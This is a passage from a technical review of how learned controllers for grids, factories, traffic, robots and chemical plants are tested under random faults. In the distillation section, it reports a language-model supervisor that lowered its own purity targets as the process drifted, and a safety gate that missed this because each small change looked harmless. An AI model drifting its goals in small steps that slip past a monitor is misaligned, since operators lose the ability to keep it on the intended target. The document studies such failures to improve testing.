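### A rule that looked useless until lines failed

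*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) gives the clearest example of a case where testing without failures would have led to the wrong design choice. The survey reviews the methods used in the contests and tests many of them on a small grid with 14 substations. The researchers trained each version of their agent five times and tested it with and without an opponent.

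One of the methods was a rule that reconnects a disconnected line if a simulation shows that this would help. Without the opponent, the rule made no significant difference. The agent survived 87% of the time steps on average with it and 90% without it. Lines rarely disconnected in these runs, so a fully trained agent used the rule less than once in 200 episodes. With the opponent, the agent used it three or four times per episode, and the rule raised average survival from 2.4% to 4.7% of the time steps, or from about 16 hours to about 32 in an episode of about four weeks.

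In tests without failures, the rule added complexity, was almost never used and brought no benefit, so someone who ran only those tests would have had good reason to delete it. A second rule, which disconnects overloaded lines before the automatic protection does, had no significant effect in either test. A trained agent used it only about once in 100 episodes even with the opponent, so these results are weak evidence of whether it would help when needed.

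Changing the list of permitted actions produced an even sharper reversal. Without the opponent, an agent restricted to nine substation changes picked by experts survived 56% of the time steps, the lowest of the four lists tested, while an agent with 133 changes survived 87%. Against the opponent, the nine-action list did best. Agents trained against the opponent survived 6.9% of the time steps with nine actions and 5.7% with 133. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that the experts had picked actions that still work when a line is missing.

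In both tests, agents generally did best when they waited to intervene until a line reached 99% of its limit. This result did not depend on the opponent, even though one might expect earlier intervention to help against attacks.

No agent finished an episode with the opponent, which is a serious weakness in all these results. Even a simple controller that simulated every permitted action and chose the best one survived only 9% of the time steps, although it had completed every episode without the opponent. When every agent fails within a few days, the test mainly measures how quickly each one fails. A rule that doubles survival from 16 to 32 hours clearly helps, but we cannot tell from this test how much it would help with milder or rarer failures. The contest organisers' warning against too aggressive an opponent applies here too.

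### Factories with random breakdowns

In factories, the usual task is job-shop scheduling. Each job must visit certain machines in a fixed order, and each machine can work on only one job at a time. The scheduler decides which job goes next, aiming to finish the last job as early as possible. Most workshops can use a dispatching rule, such as "first come, first served" or "shortest next operation first". These rules need no training, and they keep working when a machine breaks down because they choose among the jobs that can still proceed.

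Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, compared a learned scheduler with 12 dispatching rules under random breakdowns. They drew breakdown times from a Weibull distribution and repair times from a normal distribution, and set the time scale so that breakdowns were likely while jobs were in progress. An interrupted job waited on its machine and resumed after the repair.

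The comparison used the same 100 random seeds for every scheduler. At each step, the simulator also gave the learned scheduler and the rules the same list of feasible actions, which excluded any broken machine. This is fair, but it means the learned scheduler did not have to discover that a machine was down or learn to avoid it.

On 20 small problems, with up to 10 jobs and 5 machines, the learned scheduler finished 3.0% sooner than the average of the 12 rules. That average is a weak baseline because a factory would not use an average rule. The learned scheduler took 84.8 time steps on average, about 2% fewer than the 86.7 taken by the best single rule across all 20 problems.

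A harder test is to compare the learned scheduler with the best rule for each problem. The scheduler was faster on seven problems, equal on 12 and slower on one. Three of the seven wins and the one loss were by less than half a time step, within the paper's average 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 steps. The scheduler therefore clearly won on four problems, with schedules 3–5% shorter, and roughly matched the best rule on the other 16. Matching it is still useful, because the best rule differed from problem to problem and factory operators would not know in advance which one to pick.

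The larger problems ranged from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 100 jobs on 20 machines, with ten problems of each size. The average gain over the rules across them was 1.1%, falling from 2.2% at the smallest size to 0.4% at the largest.

| Jobs × machines | Learned scheduler | Best rule for that size |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 1,545 | 1,562 |
| 20 × 15 | 1,797 | 1,803 |
| 20 × 20 | 2,114 | 2,115 |
| 30 × 15 | 2,296 | 2,301 |
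| 30 × 20 | 2,691 | 2,695 |
| 50 × 15 | 3,627 | 3,575 |
| 50 × 20 | 3,651 | 3,677 |
| 100 × 20 | 6,297 | 6,268 |

The figures are average finishing times in time steps, so lower is better. The learned scheduler was ahead at six of the eight sizes, but only by 1 to 26 steps, and Lassoued and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of around 27 steps. It lost to the rule that picks the job with the shortest next operation by 52 steps with 50 jobs on 15 machines and by 29 steps with 100 jobs on 20 machines. An interval for the paired differences might be narrower and could make some of the small leads clear.

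On these larger workshops, the average over rules also counts what is effectively one rule four times, because four of the 12 rules, including "first come, first served", have identical results at every size. Adding or removing such duplicates would change the learned scheduler's reported advantage even if its performance stayed the same.

In another test, jobs also arrived at random times. In three small workshops with six to nine jobs and four machines, the learned scheduler finished on average about 2% sooner than the rules, and up to 8% sooner.

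Every run comparing the learned scheduler with the rules included breakdowns, so even its clear wins may come from better planning in general rather than from handling breakdowns especially well.

### A distillation column with four controllers

A distillation column separates a mixture of two liquids by boiling it. The lighter substance, which boils more easily, leaves mostly at the top, and the other mostly at the bottom. Purity is hard to control at both ends because an adjustment that improves it at one end usually affects the other. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested four controllers on a standard simulated column with 40 stages. The top product had to be 99% pure, and the bottom product could contain at most 1% of the lighter substance.

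The first controller used PID loops with fixed targets. The second used linear model predictive control, which approximates the plant's response as a straight-line function of the commands. The approximation is good near the operating point where engineers calculated it and worse elsewhere. In the third, a language model read the state of the column every five minutes and set the purity targets for the model predictive controller. The fourth added a safety gate, which simulated each of the language model's proposals 30 minutes ahead and blocked any that would break one of nine limits.

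The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had not trained on the column and received only a description of the situation and an instruction to minimise the error. It is therefore a different kind of learned controller from a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, but the same kind of test applies to both.

Rosenthal tested the controllers at 16 operating points away from the normal one, with different feed rates and compositions. In the target test, the column started with settings meant for normal operation and had to reach the required purities. In the disturbance test, it started at the required purities, and after five minutes the feed rate changed by 20% or the feed composition by 10%. These changes were fixed in advance and only the language model's answers were random, so Rosenthal ran each case ten times.

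The language model had a smaller error than linear model predictive control in the target test but a much larger one in the disturbance test, a weakness that the target test alone would not have revealed. The comparison used the error that 95% of runs stay below, which gives weight to bad runs. The language model's error was 0.351 times that of linear model predictive control in the target test (upper confidence bound 0.361) and 10.18 times in the disturbance test (upper bound 16.03).

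Adding the errors from the two tests would also have hidden the language model's loss in the disturbance test. The model predictive controller's error was about 162 in the target test and 0.38 in the disturbance test, because a column that starts far from its target builds up a large error whatever the controller does. The language model's gain in the target test was far larger than its loss in the disturbance test, so its total error would have been clearly lower.

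The gain in the target test is less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests, because about half of the language model's 800 runs in that test collapsed before the end. These runs have no complete error to compare, so the ratio presumably describes mainly the runs that finished.

The disturbance result arose because, in some runs, the language model treated the disturbed state of the column as the new goal. When the purity of the product fell, the model lowered the target to match, and the purity fell further. This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point and five of ten at another. Adding one clarifying line to the instructions stopped this behavior at both points, and the median error at the first fell from 6.40 to 0.126. Rosenthal did not repeat the full comparison with the new instructions, so the tenfold figure applies only to the original wording.

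Even at the normal operating point, which controller had the lower median error depended on the type of disturbance. After a 20% rise in the feed rate, the error was 0.133 with the language model and 0.013 with model predictive control alone. After a 10% increase in the lighter substance in the feed, it was 0.0038 with the language model and 0.0118 without it.

The safety gate limited the worst failures but could not undo them. At the operating point where the language model had followed the falling purity in six of ten runs, the gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77. It did not stop the drift early, because each small change of target looked harmless over the next 30 minutes. When it did block a proposal, it substituted the last accepted target, which had already drifted.

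The gate also caused problems. Of its 590 interventions, 534 occurred because the required purity of 99% was exactly the upper limit that the gate enforced, so any overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and every run ended immediately because there was no earlier target to fall back on. The gate replaced a poor target with the correct one in 318 interventions, but in 221 it replaced the correct target with itself.

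These results all come from one simulated column, and the size of the effect differed between the two language models. The second model, Nemotron-3-Super, had the same weakness in a much milder form, with an error in the disturbance test 1.7 to 2.0 times that of model predictive control. It completed only 33 of 800 runs in the target test, too few to confirm the first model's strength there. The two models also ran with different settings for randomness and reasoning, which may explain some of the difference between them.

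The table lists the main comparisons.

| System | Incident | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 36 substations | One line cut per day | Same agent without line cuts | Score fell from 58.21 to 19.10 |
| Same grid, 30 seeds | One line cut per day | Improved rule-based agent | Learned agent 49.12, rules 48.90 |
| Grid with 14 substations | Repeated line cuts | Same agent without the reconnection rule | Rule raised survival from 2.4% to 4.7% of steps |
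| 20 small workshops | Random machine breakdowns | Best of 12 rules on each problem | Faster on 7, equal on 12, slower on 1 |
| Larger workshops, 8 sizes | Random machine breakdowns | Best of 12 rules at each size | Slightly faster at 6 sizes, slower at 2 |
| Distillation column | Start far from the target | Linear model predictive control | 0.351 times the error |
| Distillation column | Sudden change in the feed | Linear model predictive control | 10.18 times the error |

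## Does training on random incidents prepare a controller for them?

Training on random incidents only sometimes prepares a controller for them. In a study of simulated traffic lights, controllers trained with road incidents handled new incidents better than controllers trained without them in seven comparisons and worse in eight. In a study of simulated robots, training on faults helped in six cases out of nine, although the tests used the same kinds of fault as the training. Some alternatives don't require earlier training on the incident, but each leaves some cases uncovered.

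### The case for varying the conditions

Domain randomisation means training a policy in a simulator whose conditions change at random from one episode to the next. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all these conditions:

maximise E[ J(π, x) ], with x drawn from D_train

Here x is the set of conditions for one episode, J is the total reward under those conditions, and D_train is the event distribution used in training. For the cooling plant, x might include the weather, the friction in the pipes and a pump trip at minute 412. A policy that does badly after every trip earns less reward, so training favors policies that respond better. Training also exposes the policy to the states that follow a trip.

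If the pump trips on only 1.2% of days, 10,000 simulated days contain about 120 days with a trip, which is little to learn from. Trainers can make trips more frequent, but that changes which policy is best. Suppose a large tank of chilled water costs $200 a day to keep cold and saves $5,000 worth of product whenever the pump trips. In the real plant, the tank saves an average of $60 a day, so it isn't worth keeping cold. If half of the training days contain a trip, it saves an average of $2,500 a day in training, and a good algorithm will learn to keep it cold. That policy loses $140 a day in the real plant. Weighting the training episodes, as in importance sampling, would correct this but make learning noisier.

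Incidents also make the task harder to learn. Cold water at the chiller outlet can mean too much cooling or a stopped pump, which require different commands. A policy without a flow reading, an alarm or a memory of earlier readings can't distinguish the two cases, so it learns a compromise between the two commands. Rewards also vary more between episodes, which makes it harder to determine whether a high reward came from a good action or a mild incident.

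### Traffic lights with and without incidents

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) tested policies from both kinds of training under both kinds of test. Its simulator, T-REX, models road networks, not factories, but the problem is similar. Learned policies set the lights at several junctions, and a blocked lane pushes traffic into the rest of the network.

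For each incident, the program randomly picks a road, a position along it, the number of blocked lanes (from one to all of them), a start time and a duration. In an artificial grid of 16 junctions, every road is equally likely to have an incident. In four networks from the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt, busier roads have more incidents. Each episode lasts an hour, and incidents can start at any time between the end of a 100-second warm-up and 20 minutes before the episode finishes. Durations follow an exponential distribution based on real incident records, with a mean of about 34 minutes if the published rate is per minute. Stationary vehicles block the lanes. Other drivers slow down or change lanes, and may take another route once they know about the incident.

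The first experiment compared learning with no incidents and learning with two per episode. In one method, IDQN, each junction learns its own Q values and shares no information with the others. In the grid, IDQN's average travel time was 145.79 seconds without incidents and 191.92 seconds with them. A greedy rule that gives green to the signal phase with the most approaching vehicles averaged 145.41 seconds without incidents and 160.78 seconds with them. IDQN was almost as fast as the greedy rule in normal traffic but 31 seconds slower with incidents, even though it had trained on them.

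The learned results come from the best stretch of ten consecutive training episodes, so they probably overstate IDQN's performance. They also come from separately trained learners, so the 46-second increase does not measure how incidents affect one fixed policy. In the Ingolstadt network with 21 junctions, however, IDQN did better than the greedy rule, averaging 263 seconds with incidents compared with 334.

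The second experiment tested fixed policies from IDQN, MPLight and FMA2C. In MPLight, all junctions share one neural network that compares the queues entering and leaving a junction. In FMA2C, regional "managers" set goals for the junctions. The table gives average travel times, in seconds, in tests with incidents. In each pair, the first number is for the policy trained without incidents and the second is for the policy trained with them. The last column is for max-pressure, an untrained rule that gives a green light where the incoming queues most exceed the outgoing ones.

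| Network | IDQN | MPLight | FMA2C | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 junctions | 235 / 239 | 192 / 179 | 269 / 252 | 194 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 215 / 260 | 218 / 248 | 248 / 198 | 266 |
| Cologne, 8 junctions | 153 / 146 | 129 / 224 | 292 / 224 | 133 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 185 / 174 | 153 / 174 | 189 / 209 | 137 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 285 / 453 | 515 / 556 | 366 / 334 | 597 |

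The policy trained without incidents was faster in eight of the 15 pairs and slower in seven, which is practically a tie, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that policies trained without incidents generalise better. If the spreads they report are standard deviations over 100 test runs, only eight of the 15 differences are more than twice their standard error, and in five of those the incident-trained policy was faster. Each number also comes from a single selected policy, so luck in training may explain some of the large differences. The results still count against the assumption that training on incidents reliably helps. In the seven-junction network, all six learned policies were slower than the untrained max-pressure rule.

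The harm in normal traffic is clearer. When the test had no incidents, policies trained with incidents were slower than those trained without them in ten of 12 pairs across the four smaller networks. The median increase was 7%, but MPLight's time in the eight-junction Cologne network rose from 93 to 178 seconds. The largest network is left out because its published figures repeat those of another network.

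### Is overfitting to blame?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the incident-trained policies may have overfitted, meaning that they learned the details of their training incidents instead of a general response. An overfitted policy should do well on its training incidents and badly on new ones. This did not happen in the grid, where travel times on new incidents were 7% longer than in training for IDQN, 5% longer for FMA2C and 6% shorter for MPLight. IDQN had not learned the task well. It averaged 224 seconds even on its training incidents, while max-pressure averaged 194 seconds in the incident test.

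In other networks the gap was larger, reaching 93% for IDQN in the three-junction Cologne network, which looks like overfitting. But incidents can't be the whole explanation, because similar gaps appeared without them. Without incidents, FMA2C was 60% slower in testing than in training in the eight-junction network, and with incidents it was 61% slower.

Another possible explanation is that the controllers encountered too few incidents in training. IDQN and MPLight trained for only 100 episodes with two incidents each, so they encountered about 200 incidents, scattered across a whole network. FMA2C trained for 1,400 episodes and encountered about 2,800. Incident training helped FMA2C in four of five networks, but helped the other two methods in only three of ten method-network pairs. This suggests that incident training may need many more episodes, although the methods differ in too many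 other ways to be sure.

How the researchers selected policies may also have affected the results. They picked each policy by its best ten consecutive training episodes. When incidents are random, those episodes may just have had mild incidents, so luck has more influence on the choice.

The study doesn't settle which method is the most robust either, because its results conflict. When the researchers added incidents to training in the grid, total travel time over the whole learning period rose by 11% for FMA2C, 18% for MPLight and 24% for IDQN. Based on such figures, they call FMA2C the most robust method, but in the test of fixed policies they find that it has the most trouble generalising.

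Part of the confusion comes from measuring percentage changes. In the grid, incidents worsened the performance of policies trained without them by 24% for FMA2C and 61% for IDQN, but FMA2C was still slower, at 269 seconds against 235. Its percentage loss was smaller because it was already slow without incidents. In the largest network, MPLight's learning appears to improve by 11% when incidents are added, evidently because it had failed to learn properly without them.

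### Power-grid agents that trained with an opponent

Incidents in training can also make learning more consistent between runs. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, trained agents on a small simulated grid with five substations, some with an opponent that could cut lines without warning and some without. The agents trained with the opponent earned less reward during training, but their rewards varied much less between the five training runs.

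Agents trained with the opponent also learned sooner. The researchers counted how many training steps an agent needed before it could run the grid through a particular week and never fail that week again. For the first of 20 test weeks, agents that received the grid as a graph of its individual elements needed an average of 1.6 million steps without the opponent and 120,000 with it. The average also fell in the other 19 weeks, and for both of the other ways of describing the grid.

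The average of 1.6 million steps may largely reflect one failed run. A run that never reached the standard counted as six million steps, and one such run plus four that needed half a million steps each would give the reported average and spread. Avoiding one failed training run in five would still be valuable.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues suggest that an opponent adds variety to a fixed set of recorded situations. Their agents had only 90 starting situations to train on, five from each of 18 weeks. Traffic simulations already vary from run to run, which might be why incidents did not make learning more stable there. In the traffic grid, the measure of how much IDQN's results varied between episodes rose about a hundredfold with incidents.

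However, the grid researchers measured learning speed during weeks when the opponent was absent, and they report no results for agents that first faced an opponent after training. Their results show that training became more reliable, but not that agents became better at handling line failures. The 2020 grid contest offers a hint that training with an opponent may help with this, because the one learned agent that had trained without an opponent lost the largest share of its score when lines failed, though it also differed from the others in other ways.

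### Robots that trained on the test's own faults

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* gave fault training a favourable test, because the training faults came from the same ranges of severity as the test faults. In 80% of training episodes, the simulated robot had one of five faults throughout, such as weak motors, stiff joints or altered ground friction. The other episodes had no faults. The table shows the average total reward (higher is better) over 30 test runs, first for an ordinary policy and then for the fault-trained one.

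| Robot | Weak motors | Stiff joints | More friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 3,612 / 3,093 | 5,093 / 3,491 | 11,958 / 12,315 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 4,542 / 5,278 | 3,816 / 4,001 | 3,796 / 3,528 |
| Humanoid | 8,168 / 11,620 | 10,108 / 12,597 | 11,099 / 14,694 |

Fault training raised the humanoid's score by 25–42% but lowered the cheetah's by 31% when its joints were stiff, even though stiff joints were among the training faults. According to the paper, such losses occur because a policy that has to work under many faults responds less precisely to any one of them. Sometimes fault training mainly made scores more consistent. For the cheetah with more friction, the average hardly changed, but the standard deviation fell from 4,085 to 410.

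The ordinary policy may do poorly because it has to suit every fault, so the researchers tried telling the policy which fault was present. They trained a second network to estimate the type and severity of the fault from recent readings and commands. A policy that received this estimate did worse than the ordinary policy in seven of the nine cases, including all six on the two robots other than the cheetah. For the cheetah with weak motors, however, it scored 7,548, more than twice the ordinary policy's score.

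An earlier comparison gives little support to training with disturbances. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) compared two ordinary algorithms with two that train against an adversary, a second learner that pushes the system to make the policy fail. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. After training, the researchers injected steps, short pulses, noise and repeating waves into the readings, the commands or the physics. The ordinary algorithms performed about as well as the adversarial ones, and the ordinary algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) was often the best of the four.

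Glossop and colleagues then added noise to the training of PPO and one of the adversarial algorithms. Policies trained without noise nearly always did best, even in noisy tests. Doubling PPO's training from one to two million steps did not help, which suggests that too little training was not the reason here. The noise was white noise, a new random error at every step, so the result may not apply to an incident that starts once and lasts for a while.

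### Building feedback into the policy

A PID controller can correct a disturbance that is new to it, because it reacts to the gap between the desired and measured values, whatever the cause. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, built this property into a learned policy for a simulated reactor. At each step, the neural network sets the weights of two PID controllers, which then calculate the commands for the coolant temperature and the feed flow.

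In one test, the concentration of the raw material in the feed jumped to 1.75 times its normal value, with no sensor to detect it. The policy with PID controllers scored −1.38 and a plain neural network −1.76, where closer to zero is better. The plain network was off target even before the jump, as an overly cautious policy would be under normal conditions. Both policies had trained on jumps to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 times the normal value, so only the size of the jump was new, although the paper presents this as a test of unforeseen disturbances.

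Feedback alone failed when the reactor's response changed direction. Close to the highest product concentration the reactor can reach, extra heat starts to destroy the product, so a controller that responds to a shortfall by adding heat makes it worse. The policy became unstable in this region and scored −4.04, still better than a PID controller with fixed weights (−6.81). When Bloor and colleagues included the region in training, the policy's score improved to −2.07.

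Feedback would not be enough after a pump trip in the cooling plant either, because adjusting the weights of a PID controller will not start the standby pump.

### Learning a correction during operation

The robot researchers' own method leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a correction learned while the robot is running. A program first records how the joints move when nothing is wrong. In operation, it compares the actual movement with the recording and adjusts the correction, which is an extra command, to reduce the difference. The correction has a fixed maximum size and fades away unless performance stays low.

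This method beat the ordinary policy in all nine cases in the table. For the humanoid with weak motors, for example, the ordinary policy scored 8,168, the fault-trained policy 11,620, and this method 13,981. In a separate test, the researchers introduced a fault from outside the training range partway through a run. The fault-trained policy's performance collapsed, but the correction recovered much of the loss.

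Under some severe faults, the humanoid did worse with the correction than without it, because adjusting individual joints could not restore its balance. The recording suits a robot that repeats the same stride, but normal temperatures and flows in a cooling plant depend on the weather and the load. The program would need a model of normal operation there, and that model could be wrong.

Letting the entire policy keep learning is riskier. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by training policies without incidents, then continuing the training with incidents added. In the grid, IDQN's travel time jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds before gradually recovering. MPLight and FMA2C had smaller jumps but got worse as they continued to learn. In the largest network, FMA2C adapted, settling at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 for the greedy rule. A city or factory would have to tolerate poor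 performance while the policy adapted.

### Recovery plans from language models

A language model can suggest how to respond to a fault in a plant it wasn't trained on. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested this on a simulated mixing plant and a simulated reactor. When a monitoring program detects a fault, the language model receives a structured description of the equipment, operating modes and limits, and proposes a plan. A simulation then runs the plan with the fault present, and fixed rules check the result. If the plan fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional safety system takes over.

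The researchers used two small OpenAI models that are far behind today's best. On the mixing plant, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run, while GPT-4o-mini failed in nine, mostly because it switched on a degraded pump or chose an unnecessary bypass. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When deposits reduced the reactor's cooling and the temperature kept rising with the cooling valve almost fully open, a successful plan was to reduce the feed, which lowered production but kept the reactor stable. Average run times ranged from 33 to 52 seconds, fast enough for many slow processes.

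The language model does not need prior examples of a fault, but Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can only test a plan against faults that someone has already modelled. The simulated test can also miss slow damage, as the safety gate in Rosenthal's distillation test did.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), from the same group, advises against using a language model where a few fixed rules already cover the faults, or where the plant has to react within milliseconds. For a tripped pump, a rule that starts the standby pump is quicker and much easier to check than a language model. The tutorial also never gives the model direct control, because a model may name equipment that does not exist or ignore an actuator's limits.

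### Keeping some types of incident for the final test

Incident training is most likely to help when the policy can detect an incident from its readings and respond usefully. Practising on pump trips, for example, is pointless if the policy can't control the standby pump. Training also needs to include enough incidents, and they need to resemble the ones the plant will have. Even then, the stiff-jointed cheetah shows that the benefit isn't guaranteed. To find out whether incident training works for its plant, a team should train several policies with incidents and several without, then test each policy both with and without incidents.

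The final test also needs held-out event types, which are types of incident that the team kept out of both training and tuning. Suppose a cooling policy trains on complete pump trips and then passes a test on new pump trips with different times and lengths. It may have learned to start the standby pump whenever the flow reads zero. That rule works for every trip in the test but does nothing when a blocked filter cuts the flow by half. Testing on new incidents drawn from the training distribution would not reveal this failure.

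A held-out incident type has to differ in its effects from the types used in training. A policy that has trained on a closed valve, for example, has largely trained on an empty supply tank too, because the readings are so similar. If the team changes the training after a poor result on blocked filters, blocked filters have become part of the tuning, and the next final test needs a different type.

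It is best to report results separately for new draws of the trained types, trained types at greater severity, and held-out types. The second group matters because training on a type of incident may not prepare a policy for a much more severe one. Vemula and Gajula's battery policy had trained on power outages but still did worse than a simple rule in the held-out winter storm.

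## Can random events reveal failures that nobody foresaw?

The injector draws random incidents from a list that somebody wrote, so random testing never includes an event that nobody foresaw. Even a held-out event type is new only to the policy, because the tester had to think of it to hold it out.

This objection is correct about events, but a listed event can still cause a failure that nobody expected. In Rosenthal's distillation test, for example, an ordinary change in the feed led the language model to lower its own purity target. Whether we can also learn about unlisted events from random tests depends on how much those events resemble the listed ones. The few experiments on this have had mixed results.

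### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

| What nobody foresaw | Example in the cooling plant | Can random draws include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The pump trips just as a production line starts up | Yes, with enough runs |
| Severity | The pump is out for three hours | Only if the specified range extends that far |
| Combination | The pump trips while the outlet sensor is frozen | Only if incidents can overlap, and often only with very many runs |
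| Type | A rag left in a pipe halves the flow | No |

Random incidents are best at revealing failures that depend on timing. Suppose a policy fails only if the pump trips in one particular ten-minute window of the day. If each simulated day has one trip at a random time, 100 days give about a 50% chance of hitting that window at least once, and 430 days give a 95% chance.

Random incidents can be only as severe as the range in the specification allows. The example specification for the cooling plant had pump outages of 10 to 120 minutes, so no number of runs would reveal a failure that begins in the third hour of an outage. The tester can extend the range beyond the worst outage on record, up to the point where even the ideal controller fails.

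### Twenty types make 1,140 triples

Twenty event types make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6), ignoring timing. The simulator used by Chervonyi and colleagues takes 48 minutes to simulate one day. At that speed, simulating one day for each pair would take about six days on a single machine, and one day for each triple would take 38 days. Testing every pair at every combination of start times five minutes apart would take about 1,400 years.

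Random draws rarely produce any particular combination of events. If each event type has a 1.2% chance of starting on any given day, independently of the others, about one day in 43 contains two or more types. But a particular pair occurs only once in 19 years of simulated operation, and a particular triple once in about 1,600 years. Raising all the event rates tenfold makes a particular triple occur about once in 690 days, and simulating that many days is feasible on a cluster of computers.

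In a small system, a tester can run every combination of failures. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, disconnected every possible set of one to five lines in a simulated 20-line power grid, 21,699 sets in all. Without a controller, the grid's average survival score fell from 70.20 after one failure to 0.93 after five. With a learned agent in charge, it was 95.10 after one failure and about 99 after two to five. The agent did slightly better with more lines missing, which is odd and needs an explanation before anyone relies on the scores. All the lines in a set also failed at the start of the run, so the test did not vary the timing of failures.

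Benchmarks mostly test one change at a time. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for comparing learning algorithms, has 44 settings that each isolate one kind of change, and a group of nine that includes a scenario with several changes at once.

### Can a listed event stand in for an unlisted one?

A controller responds to the effects of an incident, not its cause. The cooling policy receives readings and sends commands. It has no input for "rag in the pipe", so a rag matters only because it changes the flow. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over sixty robotics and control tasks, groups disruptions by whether they enter the control loop through the policy's observations, its actions or its environment. If every incident has to act through one of a few such channels, a listed event can stand in for an unlisted one with a similar effect. A test with a half-closed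 valve would then also cover a rag that nobody foresaw.

It is hard to decide what counts as similar. There are only a few channels, but the flow in a pipe can fall suddenly, gradually, in bursts or only at high load, and a policy may handle some of these much better than others.

A robot experiment by Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026), in *CAPABLE*, shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. A pretrained model moved a simulated seven-joint arm, and a second policy learned to correct its movements when a joint failed. The second policy estimates how much of each commanded movement a joint carries out, without identifying the fault, and analyses every joint in the same way. The researchers compared it with a policy of the same size that received the same information but analysed all the joints together.

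Both policies trained only with locked joints, and only four of the seven joints were ever locked. The researchers then tested them on a joint that had never been faulty in training, with a lock and with five other faults. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Fault | No correction | Comparison policy | Effect-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, joints used in training | 41.6 | 73.8 | 86.7 |
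| Lock, new joint | 24.8 | 41.9 | 59.3 |
| Lock that starts during the run, new joint | 50.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 |
| Damped movement, new joint | 45.8 | 55.6 | 67.8 |
| More friction, new joint | 40.6 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Weak motor, new joint | 44.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Restricted range, new joint | 32.7 | 54.7 | 48.2 |

Training on locks helped both policies with every unlisted fault, which supports the stand-in argument. But results on locks were less reliable for choosing between the policies. A tester who listed only locks would have chosen the effect-based policy, which is better for three of the five other faults, about the same for a weak motor, and worse for a restricted range. Khoshnazar and colleagues explain that damping, friction and late locks all suppress movement much as a lock does. Motor weakness varies in degree, and a joint with a restricted range is impaired only in some positions.

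They also repeated the lock test six times on a smaller set of tasks, leaving a different joint out of training each time. The effect-based policy's success rate ranged from 48.2% to 88.1% depending on the joint, so testing with just one left-out case can be misleading.

Testing a policy on one fault can be a poor substitute for testing it on another, even when both faults affect the same part of the same machine. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained policies to fly a small simulated aircraft with a rudder or aileron stuck in one position. They then tested the policies on "flutter", in which the faulty surface jumps between positions for up to ten seconds and then works normally again. Every policy received the position of the faulty surface. An ordinary network took it as an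 extra input, while in two other designs a second network used it to adjust the main network's internal settings.

With a stuck rudder, the three designs performed similarly. Their maximum distance from the planned path averaged 11.6 metres for the ordinary network and 9.6 and 9.7 metres for the other two. With a fluttering rudder, the averages were 79.4, 18.7 and 20.1 metres. The ordinary network strayed 160 metres in its worst run, while the other two always strayed less than 30. Testing only with stuck rudders would have given little warning of this difference. The better designs were fragile too. A version of one of them with a slightly different internal size strayed more than 150 metres during flutter.

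Two other studies tested controllers under conditions left out of training. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, trained neural networks to imitate an expert program on a small power grid, either complete or with one of six lines out of service. They then tested the networks with other lines out. An ordinary network did better than the simpler of two graph-based networks on the grids used in training, but both graph-based networks generalised better to the new outages. In *Generalist AI Control* (2026), a learned controller kept following its target under actuator limits that were absent from its training, while a conventional controller oscillated heavily.

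These results suggest listing effects rather than causes. For each sensor and actuator, the tester can include faults that are sudden, gradual, intermittent, partial, or present only in certain states, without imagining what might cause them.

The tester can also check the stand-in argument on the list itself. With 20 event types, this means choosing the best controller using 19 of them, checking whether it is also the best on the one left out, and repeating this for each type. If the policies did not train on incidents, the check needs no new simulations, because the results for all 20 types already exist. Otherwise, the tester has to retrain the policies without the left-out type each time. If the choice is often wrong, there is little reason to trust it for unlisted events. If it is usually right, that supports the argument somewhat, although the types on the list may resemble each other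 more than they resemble unlisted events.

### Searching for failures instead of drawing them

Adversarial testing searches for incidents that harm the controller instead of drawing them at random. A search that considers only harm tends to find very unlikely disasters. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by looking for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions.

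The search agent is a second program, often trained by reinforcement learning. A test run goes as follows.

1. The search agent observes the simulation, or as much of it as the simulator reveals.
2. It picks the next disturbance.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the controller under test responds.
4. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and reports whether a failure has occurred. If the run ends safely, it also reports how close it came to failure.
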